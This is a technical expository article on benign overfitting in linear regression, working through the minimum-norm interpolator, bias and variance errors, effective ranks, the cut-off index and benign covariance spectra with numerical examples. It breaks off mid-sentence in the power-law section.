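# Benign overfitting in linear regression: effective rank, cut-off indices and variance error

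## Linear regression with more parameters than data

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, by multiplying each input measurement by a weight and adding up the results. The weights are the model's parameters, and training chooses them to fit a set of examples with known labels. With at least as many parameters as examples, some choice of weights will usually reproduce every training label exactly, including its random error. A model that does this interpolates the data. Sometimes such a model still predicts new data almost as well as the best linear model could, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, state the standard criterion that the excess risk goes to zero as the number of examples grows. The excess risk is the expected squared error on new data beyond that of the best linear predictor.

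That criterion needs a small change for one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD). This method updates the weights after each example and uses each example only once, so it may not fit the training data exactly. For one-pass SGD, "benign overfitting" means that the training error falls below the noise level while the excess risk still vanishes. The true weights have a training error of about the noise level, so a model with a smaller training error must have fitted some of the noise.

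### Where the question came from

Textbooks long treated interpolating noisy data as a mistake. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes one that describes interpolating fits as "unlikely to predict future data well at all". The warning rests on a theory about classes of models. If a class is small enough, then with high probability the training error of every model in it is close to that model's error on new data, so a good fit is evidence of good prediction. The theory gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit any labels.

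In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) reported an experiment that made the warning look incomplete. They trained standard neural networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, after replacing a chosen fraction of the training labels with random ones. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every fraction tested. With all labels random, the error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing. With only some labels random, the error was lower and rose steadily with the fraction, so networks that had memorised many wrong labels were still learning from the correct ones.

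None of this refuted the classical theorems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that these theorems give conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to predict well, and that a learner without this guarantee may still predict well. The paper also shows why the classical approach cannot simply be extended. An interpolating model has zero training error, but its error on new data can never fall below the noise level. The gap between the two is therefore at least the noise level, however much data there is, so no bound that relies on the gap shrinking to zero can succeed.

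Linear regression was the natural place to look for another route, since one can calculate the error on new data directly. Bartlett, Long and their co-authors found upper and lower bounds on the error of the shortest interpolating weight vector that match up to constants in their dependence on the label noise. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, found corresponding bounds for one-pass SGD. The term "benign overfitting" is still a little awkward. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, point out that many people take "overfitting" to include poor prediction, and they use the word only in its literal sense of fitting the data too closely. Sterkenburg and his co-authors prefer "benign interpolation", which avoids the apparent contradiction but suits one-pass SGD badly.

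### The model and its excess risk

Each example consists of an input x, a vector of d numbers, and a label

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ξ,

where ⟨w*, x⟩ is the inner product (multiply coordinate by coordinate and add), w* is the vector of true weights, and ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². There are n training examples, drawn independently. The case of interest is d > n, and much of the theory also allows d to be infinite.

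The inputs x have mean zero and covariance matrix H, the average of x xᵀ over the input distribution. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the inputs along the i-th eigenvector. The eigenvalues, conventionally sorted so that λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ..., form the spectrum. The component of the weight vector w along the i-th eigenvector is w_i.

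Suppose a model uses weights w. On a new example its error is ⟨w* − w, x⟩ + ξ. Squaring this and averaging gives σ², which no predictor can avoid, plus a second term that depends on w. That second term is the excess risk:

excess risk = ∑_i λ_i (w_i − w*_i)².

Zou and his co-authors put a factor of ½ in front, which alters constants and nothing else.

The formula weights each squared error by the variance of the inputs in its direction. If λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 0.01, an error of 0.5 in the first weight adds 0.25 to the excess risk, while the same error in the second adds only 0.0025, because new inputs barely vary along the second direction. The harm from fitting noise therefore depends on whether the resulting errors fall in directions with large or small eigenvalues.

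### Infinitely many exact fits, and the shortest one

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and let y be the vector of their labels. A weight vector w fits the data exactly if Xw = y, which is a system of n equations in d unknowns. When d > n and the rows of X are linearly independent, an exact fit exists for any labels. It is never unique, because adding a nonzero vector v with Xv = 0 to w leaves every training prediction unchanged. The exact fits form an affine subspace of dimension d − n.

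Two directions and a single training example are enough to see this. Keep the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, let the true weights be w* = (1, 1), and let the one input be x = (1, 0.1), which has a typical size in each direction. The noiseless label would be 1.1. If the noise happens to be 0.5, the observed label is 1.6, and every pair of weights with w_1 + 0.1 w_2 = 1.6 fits it exactly. These are four of them:

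| Exact fit (w_1, w_2) | Length | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 16) | 16 | 3.25 |
| (1, 6) | 6.08 | 0.25 |
| (1.25, 3.5) | 3.72 | 0.125 |
| (1.58, 0.16) | 1.59 | 0.35 |

All four have zero training error, and their excess risks differ by a factor of 26. The training data cannot tell them apart, so what matters is which of them the training method reaches. The last row is the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. It is not the best of the four, but finding the best one would require knowing w*. In general the minimum-norm interpolator has the closed form

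ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Theorists study this solution because gradient descent leads to it. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weight vector in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. For squared error, that direction is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a combination of the training inputs at every step, and with a small enough step size they converge to an exact fit of that form. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) use this argument in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* to prove that the limit is the minimum-norm solution. An exact fit of this form has the smallest norm because any other exact fit equals it plus a nonzero vector v with Xv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and hence to the solution itself, so by Pythagoras's theorem adding it increases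 the length. In the example, gradient descent moves along the ray through (1, 0.1) until it meets the line of exact fits at (1.58, 0.16).

Zhang and his co-authors made the same argument, cautiously, for SGD run until it fits every label. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they computed the minimum-norm fit with and without preprocessing the images. Preprocessing raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. This shows that a small norm does not by itself explain low test error. It does not show that a larger-norm fit would do as well on the same inputs, because the two norms belong to different representations of the images. The explanation must also involve the covariance of the inputs.

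### Ridge regression, gradient descent and one-pass SGD

Three other methods appear beside the minimum-norm interpolator throughout the theory. Ridge regression adds a penalty on length to the training error. It minimises (1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², where λ ≥ 0, without a subscript, is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the eigenvalues. Its solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

with I the identity matrix. A positive penalty pulls the weights towards zero and generally leaves the training labels not quite fitted. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution tends to the minimum-norm interpolator, which for that reason also goes by the name "ridgeless" regression.

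Gradient descent uses all n examples at every step. With stepsize η, and starting from w = 0, each step makes the replacement

w ← w + (η/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw).

Gradient descent interpolates the training data if it runs forever. If it stops after t steps, it does not interpolate, and the choice of t regularizes the solution in much the same way as the ridge penalty.

One-pass SGD looks at one example at a time and then discards it. With a constant stepsize γ, the t-th step is

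w ← w + γ (y_t − ⟨w, x_t⟩) x_t, for t = 1, ..., n.

The version of SGD that Zou and his co-authors analyse outputs the average of the n successive weight vectors, from the starting point to the one before the final update. This iterate averaging smooths out the fluctuations that noisy labels keep causing in the weights when the stepsize is constant. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, instead take the last weight vector and reduce the stepsize in stages during the run, so "SGD" can refer to different procedures in this literature.

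One-pass SGD need not fit the training data exactly, and how closely it fits depends on the spectrum. Zou and his co-authors show this in simulations with d = 2,000, noise variance 1 and true weights w*_i = 1/i, averaged over 20 runs. With eigenvalues 1/i, the training error ended below the noise level and predictions on new data were poor, so the overfitting was harmful. With eigenvalues 1/(i (log i)²), which decay slightly faster, the training error was again well below the noise level but the excess risk vanished, so the overfitting was benign. With eigenvalues 1/i², SGD also predicted well, but it tended not to fit the training data, so its good predictions come from regularisation rather than benign overfitting.

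### Bias error and variance error

The excess risk has two sources, and the rest of the theory consists largely of estimating them. Bias error comes from failing to recover the signal w*, which can happen even when the labels have no noise. Variance error comes from label noise entering the estimate, and it would be present even if the signal were zero.

For the minimum-norm interpolator the separation is exact. Substituting y = Xw* + ξ, where ξ is now the vector of all n noise terms, into the closed form gives

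ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X w* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ.

The first term is the projection of w* onto the space that the training inputs span. It loses whatever part of w* is perpendicular to all of them. The second term is the label noise, turned into weights. The noise has mean zero, so the cross-term between the two parts disappears on averaging over it, and the excess risk becomes a plain sum. Hastie and his co-authors write the parts as

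bias error = ‖Πw*‖²_H and variance error = (σ²/n) tr(Ĥ⁺H).

Here Π is the projection onto the directions perpendicular to every training input, and ‖v‖²_H = ∑_i λ_i v_i². Ĥ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance matrix, Ĥ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The variance error does not depend on w*.

In the two-direction example, the fitted weights average (1.09, 0.11) over the noise, while the true weights are (1, 1). Most of the second weight is lost, but the bias error is only 0.016 because the input has low variance in that direction. The variance error is 0.98σ², so one spare direction is not enough to make interpolation benign. The input is ten times larger in the first direction than in the second, so the shortest fit puts almost all of the noise into the first weight, where errors affect predictions most.

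For one-pass SGD, Zou et al. define the same two errors using two hypothetical runs on the same inputs. The first run uses noiseless labels, and its deviation from w* gives the bias error. The second starts at w* and uses the noisy labels, so its deviation from w* is due only to noise and gives the variance error. The two deviations add up to that of the actual run, and the excess risk is at most (√bias + √variance)², which is never more than twice the sum of the two errors.

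The bias error can rise as the variance error falls. Suppose all eigenvalues equal 1 and the inputs are Gaussian. Hastie and his co-authors calculate that the minimum-norm interpolator then has an average bias error of ‖w*‖²(1 − n/d). For large n and d, its variance error is close to σ²n/(d − n), which grows without limit as d decreases towards n. With n = 100 and d = 1,000, the variance error is only about 0.11σ², but the bias error is 0.9‖w*‖². Adding more directions with eigenvalue 1 reduces the variance error further and increases the bias error.

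## How the minimum-norm interpolator absorbs label noise

An uneven spectrum can ease the trade-off between variance error and bias error that equal eigenvalues impose on the minimum-norm interpolator. If a few eigenvalues are large and very many are small, the interpolator can learn the signal along the large-variance directions and fit most of the noise along the small-variance ones. Bartlett and colleagues derived a condition for small variance error that applies to any spectrum and any finite sample size n. The condition depends only on n and the eigenvalues, and it does not determine how much of the signal the interpolator preserves.

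### The variance error as a trace

Fitting labels that contain noise ξ adds the term Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ to the weights. Inserting this term into the formula for the excess risk gives ξᵀCξ, where

C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹ X H Xᵀ (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The factor (XXᵀ)⁻¹ converts the n noise values into n coefficients, one for each training example, and Xᵀ adds up the training inputs with these coefficients. If the noise terms are independent with variance σ², products of different noise terms average to zero, which leaves

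variance error = σ² tr(C).

This is the same quantity as (σ²/n) tr(Ĥ⁺H), in a form that is easier to estimate because XXᵀ is an n × n matrix however large d is. A single draw of the noise can give an error above the average, σ² tr(C), but for Gaussian noise, ξᵀCξ exceeds (4t + 2)σ² tr(C) with probability at most e^(−t). A similar bound holds for sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution.

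The trace of C shows why having only as many parameters as data points is not enough to make the variance error small. Suppose d = n, all eigenvalues equal 1 and the inputs are Gaussian, so that C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is then about 4n, so each of the n eigenvalues of the inverse is at least about 1/(4n), and the trace is at least about 1/4. The variance error therefore cannot fall below roughly a quarter of the noise variance as n grows, and it is usually far higher.

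### One term for each direction

Bartlett and colleagues sort the trace by eigenvector. Let v_i be the i-th eigenvector of H, and let z_i = Xv_i/√λ_i. This is the list of the n values that the training inputs take along v_i, rescaled to have variance 1. Then

XXᵀ = ∑_i λ_i z_i z_iᵀ and tr(C) = ∑_i λ_i² z_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²z_i.

The i-th term in the trace is the variance error that the i-th weight causes, in units of σ². It is awkward to estimate directly, because z_i also appears inside XXᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after one adds a single product zzᵀ to it, separates the two:

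i-th term = λ_i² z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²z_i / (1 + λ_i z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹z_i)².

Here A₋ᵢ is XXᵀ with direction i left out. The separation is useful only if z_i and A₋ᵢ are independent, and the proof gets this independence from its strongest assumption. Whitening an input means dividing its component along each eigenvector by that component's standard deviation. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the whitened components are sub-Gaussian and independent of one another, not just uncorrelated. The vector z_i is then independent of A₋ᵢ, and its n entries are independent too, so its squared length is close to n with very high probability.

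### The tail's share of XXᵀ

Now split the directions after the first k. The tail's share of XXᵀ is the matrix

A_k = ∑_{i>k} λ_i z_i z_iᵀ,

whose entry in row a and column b is the inner product of the tail parts of training inputs a and b. On average, each diagonal entry equals the tail sum ∑_{i>k} λ_i and each off-diagonal entry is zero. The average of A_k is therefore the tail sum times the identity matrix. Everything that follows depends on whether a single random draw of A_k is close to this average.

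Suppose there are n = 100 Gaussian inputs, five head directions with eigenvalue 1, and 10,000 tail directions with eigenvalue 0.001, so the tail sum is 10. Each diagonal entry of A_k has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.14, and each off-diagonal entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The tail parts of different training inputs therefore have almost the same length and are almost perpendicular. Though individually small, the 9,900 off-diagonal entries together spread out the eigenvalues of A_k. For m equal tail eigenvalues λ, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of A_k lie roughly between λ(√m − √n)² and λ(√m + √n)². The table shows what happens when the same tail sum is concentrated in fewer directions.

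| Tail (sum 10 in each case) | Tail directions per example | Eigenvalues of A_k |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.001 | 100 | 8.1 to 12.1 |
| 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 | 10 | 4.7 to 17.3 |
| 200 eigenvalues of 0.05 | 2 | 0.9 to 29.1 |

A_k is close to 10 times the identity when there are 100 tail directions per example, but far from it when there are two, even though its average is the same in both cases.

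For a general tail, Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−n/c), every eigenvalue of A_k lies between

(1/c) ∑_{i>k} λ_i − c n λ_{k+1} and c (∑_{i>k} λ_i + n λ_{k+1}),

where c is a constant that depends only on how heavy the tails of the whitened inputs are. To prove this, they first fix a unit vector v. Then vᵀA_kv = ∑_{i>k} λ_i(vᵀz_i)² is a weighted sum of independent terms with the tail sum as its mean, and a standard concentration inequality limits how far it strays. They then need the same control over all unit vectors at once. They choose a grid of at most 9ⁿ vectors that comes within a distance of 1/4 of every unit vector, and add up the probabilities of failure over the grid. Each probability must be exponentially small in n for the sum to stay small, and achieving that costs the extra term in nλ_{k+1}.

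The upper and lower limits agree up to a constant factor once the tail sum is well above nλ_{k+1}. Dividing by λ_{k+1} turns this condition into a statement about the effective rank

r_k = (∑_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1},

namely that r_k ≥ bn for a large enough constant b. If the tail has m equal eigenvalues, r_k = m. If one tail eigenvalue dominates the rest, r_k is close to 1.

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, give a short argument that some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Direction k+1 contributes λ_{k+1}z_{k+1}z_{k+1}ᵀ to A_k, so the largest eigenvalue of A_k is at least about nλ_{k+1}. The smallest eigenvalue is at most the average, which is about the tail sum. The eigenvalues can therefore lie within a constant factor of each other only if the tail sum is at least a constant times nλ_{k+1}.

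### The tail as a ridge penalty

Write X_h for the head columns of X, so that XXᵀ = X_hX_hᵀ + A_k. When A_k is close to the tail sum times the identity, the fitted head weights are approximately

ŵ_h ≈ X_hᵀ(X_hX_hᵀ + nλ̃I)⁻¹y, with λ̃ = (1/n) ∑_{i>k} λ_i.

This is the ridge regression solution with penalty λ̃ for a model that has only the head directions. In the example λ̃ = 10/100 = 0.1, which is small next to the head eigenvalues of 1. The penalty comes from the tail parts of the training inputs, which are long and nearly perpendicular to one another, and not from a term in the training objective. The approximation holds only up to constant factors, because the eigenvalues of A_k agree only up to constant factors.

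The minimum-norm interpolator is approximately a ridge regression on the head plus a correction in the tail that makes the training error zero. On the training inputs, the tail part predicts A_k(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is approximately nλ̃(X_hX_hᵀ + nλ̃I)⁻¹y. The latter expression is the residual of the ridge regression on the head. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe the two parts as a prediction component and an overfitting component, and they call the effect of the tail "self-induced regularization". They distinguish it from implicit regularization, which comes from the choice of training algorithm. Self-induced regularization also depends on the distribution of the data, so the same algorithm can be well regularized on one data set and badly regularized on another.

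Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate the two components by fitting a linear model to 60 noisy samples of cos(3x), with cosines of increasing frequency as inputs. With 2,000 cosines of equal variance, the minimum-norm fit passes through every sample but is close to zero elsewhere. When they divide the m-th cosine by m, the fit follows the true curve, and its high-frequency terms make it pass through the noisy samples. This example shows the mechanism at only one sample size. Its variances fall as 1/m², which is too fast for the variance error to vanish as n grows.

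### What each direction costs

It remains to add up the terms of the trace. For a head direction, dropping the 1 from the denominator of the i-th term can only make the term larger, and then λ_i cancels:

i-th term ≤ z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²z_i / (z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹z_i)².

The matrix A₋ᵢ is A_k plus the contributions of the k − 1 other head directions, so all of its eigenvalues are at least of order nλ̃, and all but k − 1 are also at most of that order. Since z_i has squared length about n, the numerator is at most of order n/(nλ̃)². If k is a small fraction of n, dropping the components of z_i along the k − 1 exceptional eigenvectors removes only a small part of its length, so the denominator is at least of order (n/(nλ̃))². The ratio is therefore at most of order 1/n, whatever the values of λ_i and λ̃, and the k head directions together contribute at most about k/n.

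Tsigler and Bartlett recall the usual argument for the variance error of ordinary least squares when the number of parameters k is much smaller than n. The noise vector has n entries, and fitting the model keeps only its projection onto a k-dimensional space. The average squared length of that projection is kσ², or σ²k/n per example.

For a tail direction, the i-th term is λ_i²z_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²z_i, and the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is at least of order nλ̃. The term is therefore at most of order λ_i²n/(nλ̃)², which simplifies to (1/n)(λ_i/λ̃)². Summing over the tail gives

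n ∑_{i>k} λ_i² / (∑_{i>k} λ_i)² = n/R_k, where R_k = (∑_{i>k} λ_i)² / ∑_{i>k} λ_i²

is the second effective rank. For m equal tail eigenvalues R_k = m, so the tail costs n/m.

In the example, each of the five head directions adds about 0.01σ² to the variance error. Each of the 10,000 tail directions adds only 10⁻⁶σ², because its eigenvalue is a hundredth of λ̃. The total is about 0.05σ² + 0.01σ² = 0.06σ², even though the model fits all 100 noisy labels exactly. The same calculation gives 0.15σ² with a tail of 1,000 directions and 0.55σ² with a tail of 200. The last estimate is rough, because A_k is then far from a multiple of the identity.

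We can check the tail's variance contribution of 0.01σ² from the predictions. If we ignore the head, the coefficient on training example a is its noise ξ_a divided by 10. The inner product of that example's tail part with itself is 10, so the model reproduces ξ_a in full. A new input's tail part has an inner product of only about 0.1 in size, with random sign, with each training tail. Each training example's noise is therefore multiplied by about 0.1/10 = 0.01 in the new prediction, and the 100 independent terms have a combined variance of about 100 × 0.01²σ² = 0.01σ².

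### Why there are two effective ranks

The argument uses two ranks because no single number can replace both. The first, r_k, is the ratio of the tail sum to the largest tail eigenvalue, and it determines whether the tail acts as a uniform penalty. The second, R_k, depends on all the tail eigenvalues and determines how much noise the tail weights carry into new predictions.

For instance, with n still at 100, suppose one tail has 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 and another has 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 and 90,000 of 0.0001. Both sum to 10 and both have r_k = 1,000. But R_k is 1,000 for the even tail and about 9,200 for the uneven one, so their variance terms, n/R_k, are 0.1 and about 0.011. Using r_k in place of R_k would overstate the uneven tail's term about ninefold, because most of its eigenvalues are far smaller than the largest.

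Using R_k alone fails in a different way. Suppose the spectrum has one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 of 0.001, and all of it is treated as tail by setting k = 0. Then R_0 is about 120, which exceeds n and gives an estimated variance error of n/R_0 ≈ 0.83. The true variance error is about 0.02. The estimate is wrong because r_0 is only 11, so XXᵀ is not close to a multiple of the identity. The direction with eigenvalue 1 dominates XXᵀ, and it contributes 1/n to the variance error when counted as head.

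Bartlett and colleagues prove that the two ranks satisfy r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². If r_k ≥ bn for a constant b, then R_k ≥ bn as well, and the tail contributes at most 1/b to the variance error. Benign overfitting requires this contribution to vanish as n grows, so R_k must grow faster than n. R_k is at most the number of nonzero tail eigenvalues, so that number must also grow faster than n, which is why benign overfitting requires heavy overparameterisation.

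*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression (2023)* describes a large effective rank as a guarantee that the small eigenvalues are roughly equal, which is right when the tail has only a modest multiple of n directions, because that leaves no room for large differences. With many more directions, the tail can be quite uneven, as the 90,100-direction example shows. The important condition is that no small group of tail eigenvalues makes up most of the sum of squares, unless there are enough directions in total to compensate.

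### The cut-off index and the matching bounds

So far k has been any position at which the tail behaves well. Bartlett and colleagues take the earliest one:

k* = min{k ≥ 0 : r_k ≥ bn}.

If no k satisfies the condition, k* is infinite. The condition r_k ≥ bn is equivalent to λ_{k+1} ≤ λ̃/b, where λ̃ is the ridge penalty, so the eigenvalues are at least λ̃/b up to k* and at most λ̃/b beyond it. In the running example, r_4 is 11 and r_5 is 10,000, so k* = 5 for any b up to 100.

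Their theorem then has two cases, with constants b, c and c₁ that depend only on the sub-Gaussian constant of the whitened inputs.

If k* < n/c₁, the noise adds at most

c log(1/δ) σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ that is not exponentially small in n. The average excess risk is at least

(σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

If k* ≥ n/c₁, the average excess risk is at least σ²/c, whatever the true weights are. In that case interpolation is never benign.

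When the noise is not Gaussian, σ² is the noise's sub-Gaussian constant in the upper bound and its smallest variance at any input in the lower bound. The two bounds otherwise differ only by constants and the factor log(1/δ). The upper bound alone could be pessimistic, but the lower bound means that no sharper analysis can prove a much smaller variance error for the same spectrum.

The lower bound starts from the same formula for the i-th term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²z_i / (z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹z_i)² is at least 1/‖z_i‖², which is about 1/n. This holds for any matrix A₋ᵢ, so no arrangement of the other directions can push the ratio below about 1/n. Restoring the 1 that the upper bound dropped gives

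i-th term ≥ (1/(cn)) (1 + (λ̃ + λ_{k+1})/λ_i)⁻²,

with λ̃ again equal to the tail sum after k, divided by n. A direction thus costs about 1/n if its eigenvalue is well above λ̃, and about (1/n)(λ_i/λ̃)² if its eigenvalue is well below, just as in the upper bound.

These limits hold with high probability for each direction separately, but there may be infinitely many directions, so adding up the probabilities of failure would not work. Bartlett and colleagues instead use the fact that if each of many non-negative quantities, not necessarily independent, exceeds its own threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum exceeds half the sum of the thresholds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

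The case k* ≥ n/c₁ follows from the same inequality. Take k to be a constant fraction of n and suppose r_k < bn. Then λ̃ < bλ_{k+1}, so the implicit penalty is at most a constant multiple of each of the first k + 1 eigenvalues. This is too weak to suppress noise in any of these directions, so each contributes at least a constant times 1/n to the variance error. Since k is a constant fraction of n, the total is at least a constant. The interpolator then behaves like a least-squares fit with nearly as many parameters as examples.

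An upper bound from one choice of k cannot lie below the lower bound from another. For every k that satisfies r_k ≥ bn and is a small enough fraction of n, the tail sum has the same order as the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, so all such choices give the same λ̃ up to a constant. For this λ̃, the sum of the head and tail contributions to the variance is smallest when the split is at k*. Moving the split earlier replaces a head contribution of about 1/n with a tail contribution of (1/n)(λ_i/λ̃)², which is at least as large, up to constants, for every direction before k*.

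The theorem does not specify its constants, which limits its use for a single data set. With n = 100 and the tail of 200 eigenvalues of 0.05, r_5 = 2n. If b is 1.5, then k* = 5, but if b is 3, no k qualifies and k* is infinite. In both cases the variance error is a sizeable fraction of σ², but the theorem does not determine whether that fraction is a third or a half. It is more useful for describing how the variance error changes as n and the spectrum change together.

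### Effective dimension

The head and tail costs combine into a single number. With λ̃ equal to the tail sum after k* divided by n, define the effective dimension

D = k* + (1/λ̃²) ∑_{i>k*} λ_i².

Dividing by n and substituting for λ̃ gives

D/n = k*/n + n ∑_{i>k*} λ_i² / (∑_{i>k*} λ_i)² = k*/n + n/R_{k*}.

The variance error is therefore of order σ²D/n, about the same as for ordinary least squares with D parameters. In the running example, the tail contributes 10,000 × 0.001²/0.1² = 1, so D = 6. The model has 10,005 parameters and fits 100 noisy labels exactly, but its variance error is about the same as that of a six-parameter regression.

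Wu and colleagues state the result in this form for ridge regression with any penalty λ ≥ 0, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the case λ = 0. An explicit penalty simply adds to the one that the tail supplies:

λ̃ = λ + (1/n) ∑_{i>k*} λ_i,

and k* becomes the first k at which λ + (1/n) ∑_{i>k} λ_i is at least a constant times λ_{k+1}. The variance error is again of order σ²D/n, with the difference that the lower bound stops growing once D exceeds n. Adding λ = 0.1 to the running example doubles λ̃ to 0.2 and cuts the tail's contribution to D from 1 to 0.25, while k* stays at 5. As *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution (2025)* points out, the effective rank of the tail then depends on the amount of regularisation as well as on the covariance. A spectrum whose tail is too short to regularise an interpolator may work perfectly well with a ridge penalty, although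 the model then no longer fits the labels exactly.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

Some of the assumptions are mild. The average label at each input must be a linear function of the input, which makes the cross-term between signal and noise vanish. The eigenvalues must have a finite sum, or the effective ranks would not exist. The lower bound requires noise variance of at least σ² at every input, and the upper bound requires noise with sub-Gaussian tails. The training inputs must still span n dimensions after projecting out any single eigenvector, so that every A₋ᵢ is invertible. Jointly Gaussian inputs and labels meet all of these conditions when more than n eigenvalues are nonzero.

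The conditions on the whitened components are more demanding. Independence makes z_i independent of A₋ᵢ in each term of the trace. It also makes vᵀA_kv a sum of independent terms, so A_k stays close to its average. Sub-Gaussian tails make the failure probability for each grid vector so small that the sum over 9ⁿ of them is still small, and they keep the squared length of every head vector z_i close to n.

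Sub-Gaussian tails would not be enough without independence, as a counterexample from Tsigler and Bartlett shows. They multiply any sub-Gaussian input vector by √2 or 0, each with probability 1/2. The new input is still sub-Gaussian and has the same covariance, so the effective ranks do not change. But with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, at least one of the n training inputs is the zero vector. XXᵀ then has no inverse, and no weights can fit a nonzero label on that input. The components of the new input are uncorrelated but far from independent, since the multiplier sets them all to zero at once.

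The counterexample also shows that the proof needs independence to ensure that the tail parts of all n training inputs have the same length to within a constant factor. Their squared lengths are the diagonal entries of A_k, so if one tail part is much shorter than the rest, the smallest eigenvalue of A_k falls with it, and the interpolator needs much larger weights to fit that example's noise. Tsigler and Bartlett therefore drop independence from their upper bounds and assume directly that the eigenvalues of A_k lie within a constant factor of each other. Their lower bound on the variance error still requires independent components. Without independence, σ²D/n therefore still limits how large the variance error can be, but the true error may be smaller for some distributions. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) assumes that inputs are not too often close to zero, which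 allows heavier-tailed input distributions.

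## Which covariance spectra make interpolation benign

Benign overfitting concerns what happens as n grows, so it depends on whether the spectrum changes with n as well as on the bound σ²D/n for a single data set. The spectrum may stay fixed, as when more examples of the same kind are collected, or it may change, usually because the number of parameters d also grows. The minimum-norm interpolator behaves very differently in the two cases.

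Bartlett and colleagues scale the inputs so that λ_1 = 1 and call a sequence of spectra benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r_0/n all go to zero. The first two conditions make the variance error vanish, and the third concerns the signal. When λ_1 = 1, r_0 is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and r_0/n is the largest ridge penalty the tail could supply. A small r_0/n is enough to preserve any signal of bounded length, but a particular signal may be preserved without it. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, state the exact requirement, which is that four quantities vanish. Two of them are σ√(k*/n) and σ√(n/R_{k*}), and the other two depend on the true weights.

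The definition of k* contains a constant b that the theory does not specify. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, prove that its value does not affect which sequences meet the three conditions. The examples below use b = 10.

### Spectra that stay fixed as n grows

Bartlett and colleagues prove that an infinite spectrum with eigenvalues λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k+1) is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Here α sets the main rate of decay and β sets a logarithmic correction.

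If α < 1, or if α = 1 and β ≤ 1, the eigenvalues decay so slowly that their sum is infinite. The average squared length of an input is therefore infinite, and r_0/n cannot go to zero.

If α > 1, the decay is too fast. Take β = 0 and replace the tail sum by an integral:

∑_{i>k} i^(−α) ≈ k^(1−α)/(α − 1).

Dividing by λ_{k+1} ≈ k^(−α) gives

r_k ≈ k/(α − 1).

Setting r_k = bn gives k* ≈ (α − 1)bn. So k*, roughly the number of directions the interpolator fits, grows in proportion to n, and k*/n does not go to zero. The theorem on the variance error then gives a lower bound of a constant times σ² at every sample size.

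That leaves α = 1 with β > 1. The same integral now gives a tail sum of about 1/((β − 1) ln^(β−1) k), and dividing by λ_{k+1} gives

r_k ≈ k ln k/(β − 1).

The extra factor ln k makes r_k grow faster than k, which is just enough. Solving r_k = bn gives k* ≈ (β − 1)bn/ln n. The sum of squared tail eigenvalues is about 1/(k ln^(2β) k), so R_k ≈ k ln²k/(β − 1)², and therefore

k*/n ≈ (β − 1)b/ln n and n/R_{k*} ≈ (β − 1)/(b ln n).

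Both go to zero, but only as fast as 1/ln n. Going from a thousand examples to a million halves them.

No fixed infinite spectrum can do much better. Write S_k for the tail sum beyond k. By the definition of r_k, each further direction removes a fraction 1/r_k of what remains:

S_{k+1} = S_k (1 − 1/r_k).

If the eigenvalues have a finite sum, S_k must shrink to zero, and Bartlett and colleagues show that this happens exactly when the series ∑ 1/r_k diverges. So r_k cannot grow too quickly, because the series diverges for r_k = k ln k but converges for r_k = k ln²k. But the variance error vanishes only if r_k grows faster than k, which requires the eigenvalues to decay slowly. r_k must therefore grow at a rate between k and slightly more than k ln k, which is why the theorem allows only one value of α.

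### The size of the variance error under a power law

The bounds show that a power law with α > 1 leaves a variance error of order σ². Random matrix theory gives the constant. Let κ be the number that solves

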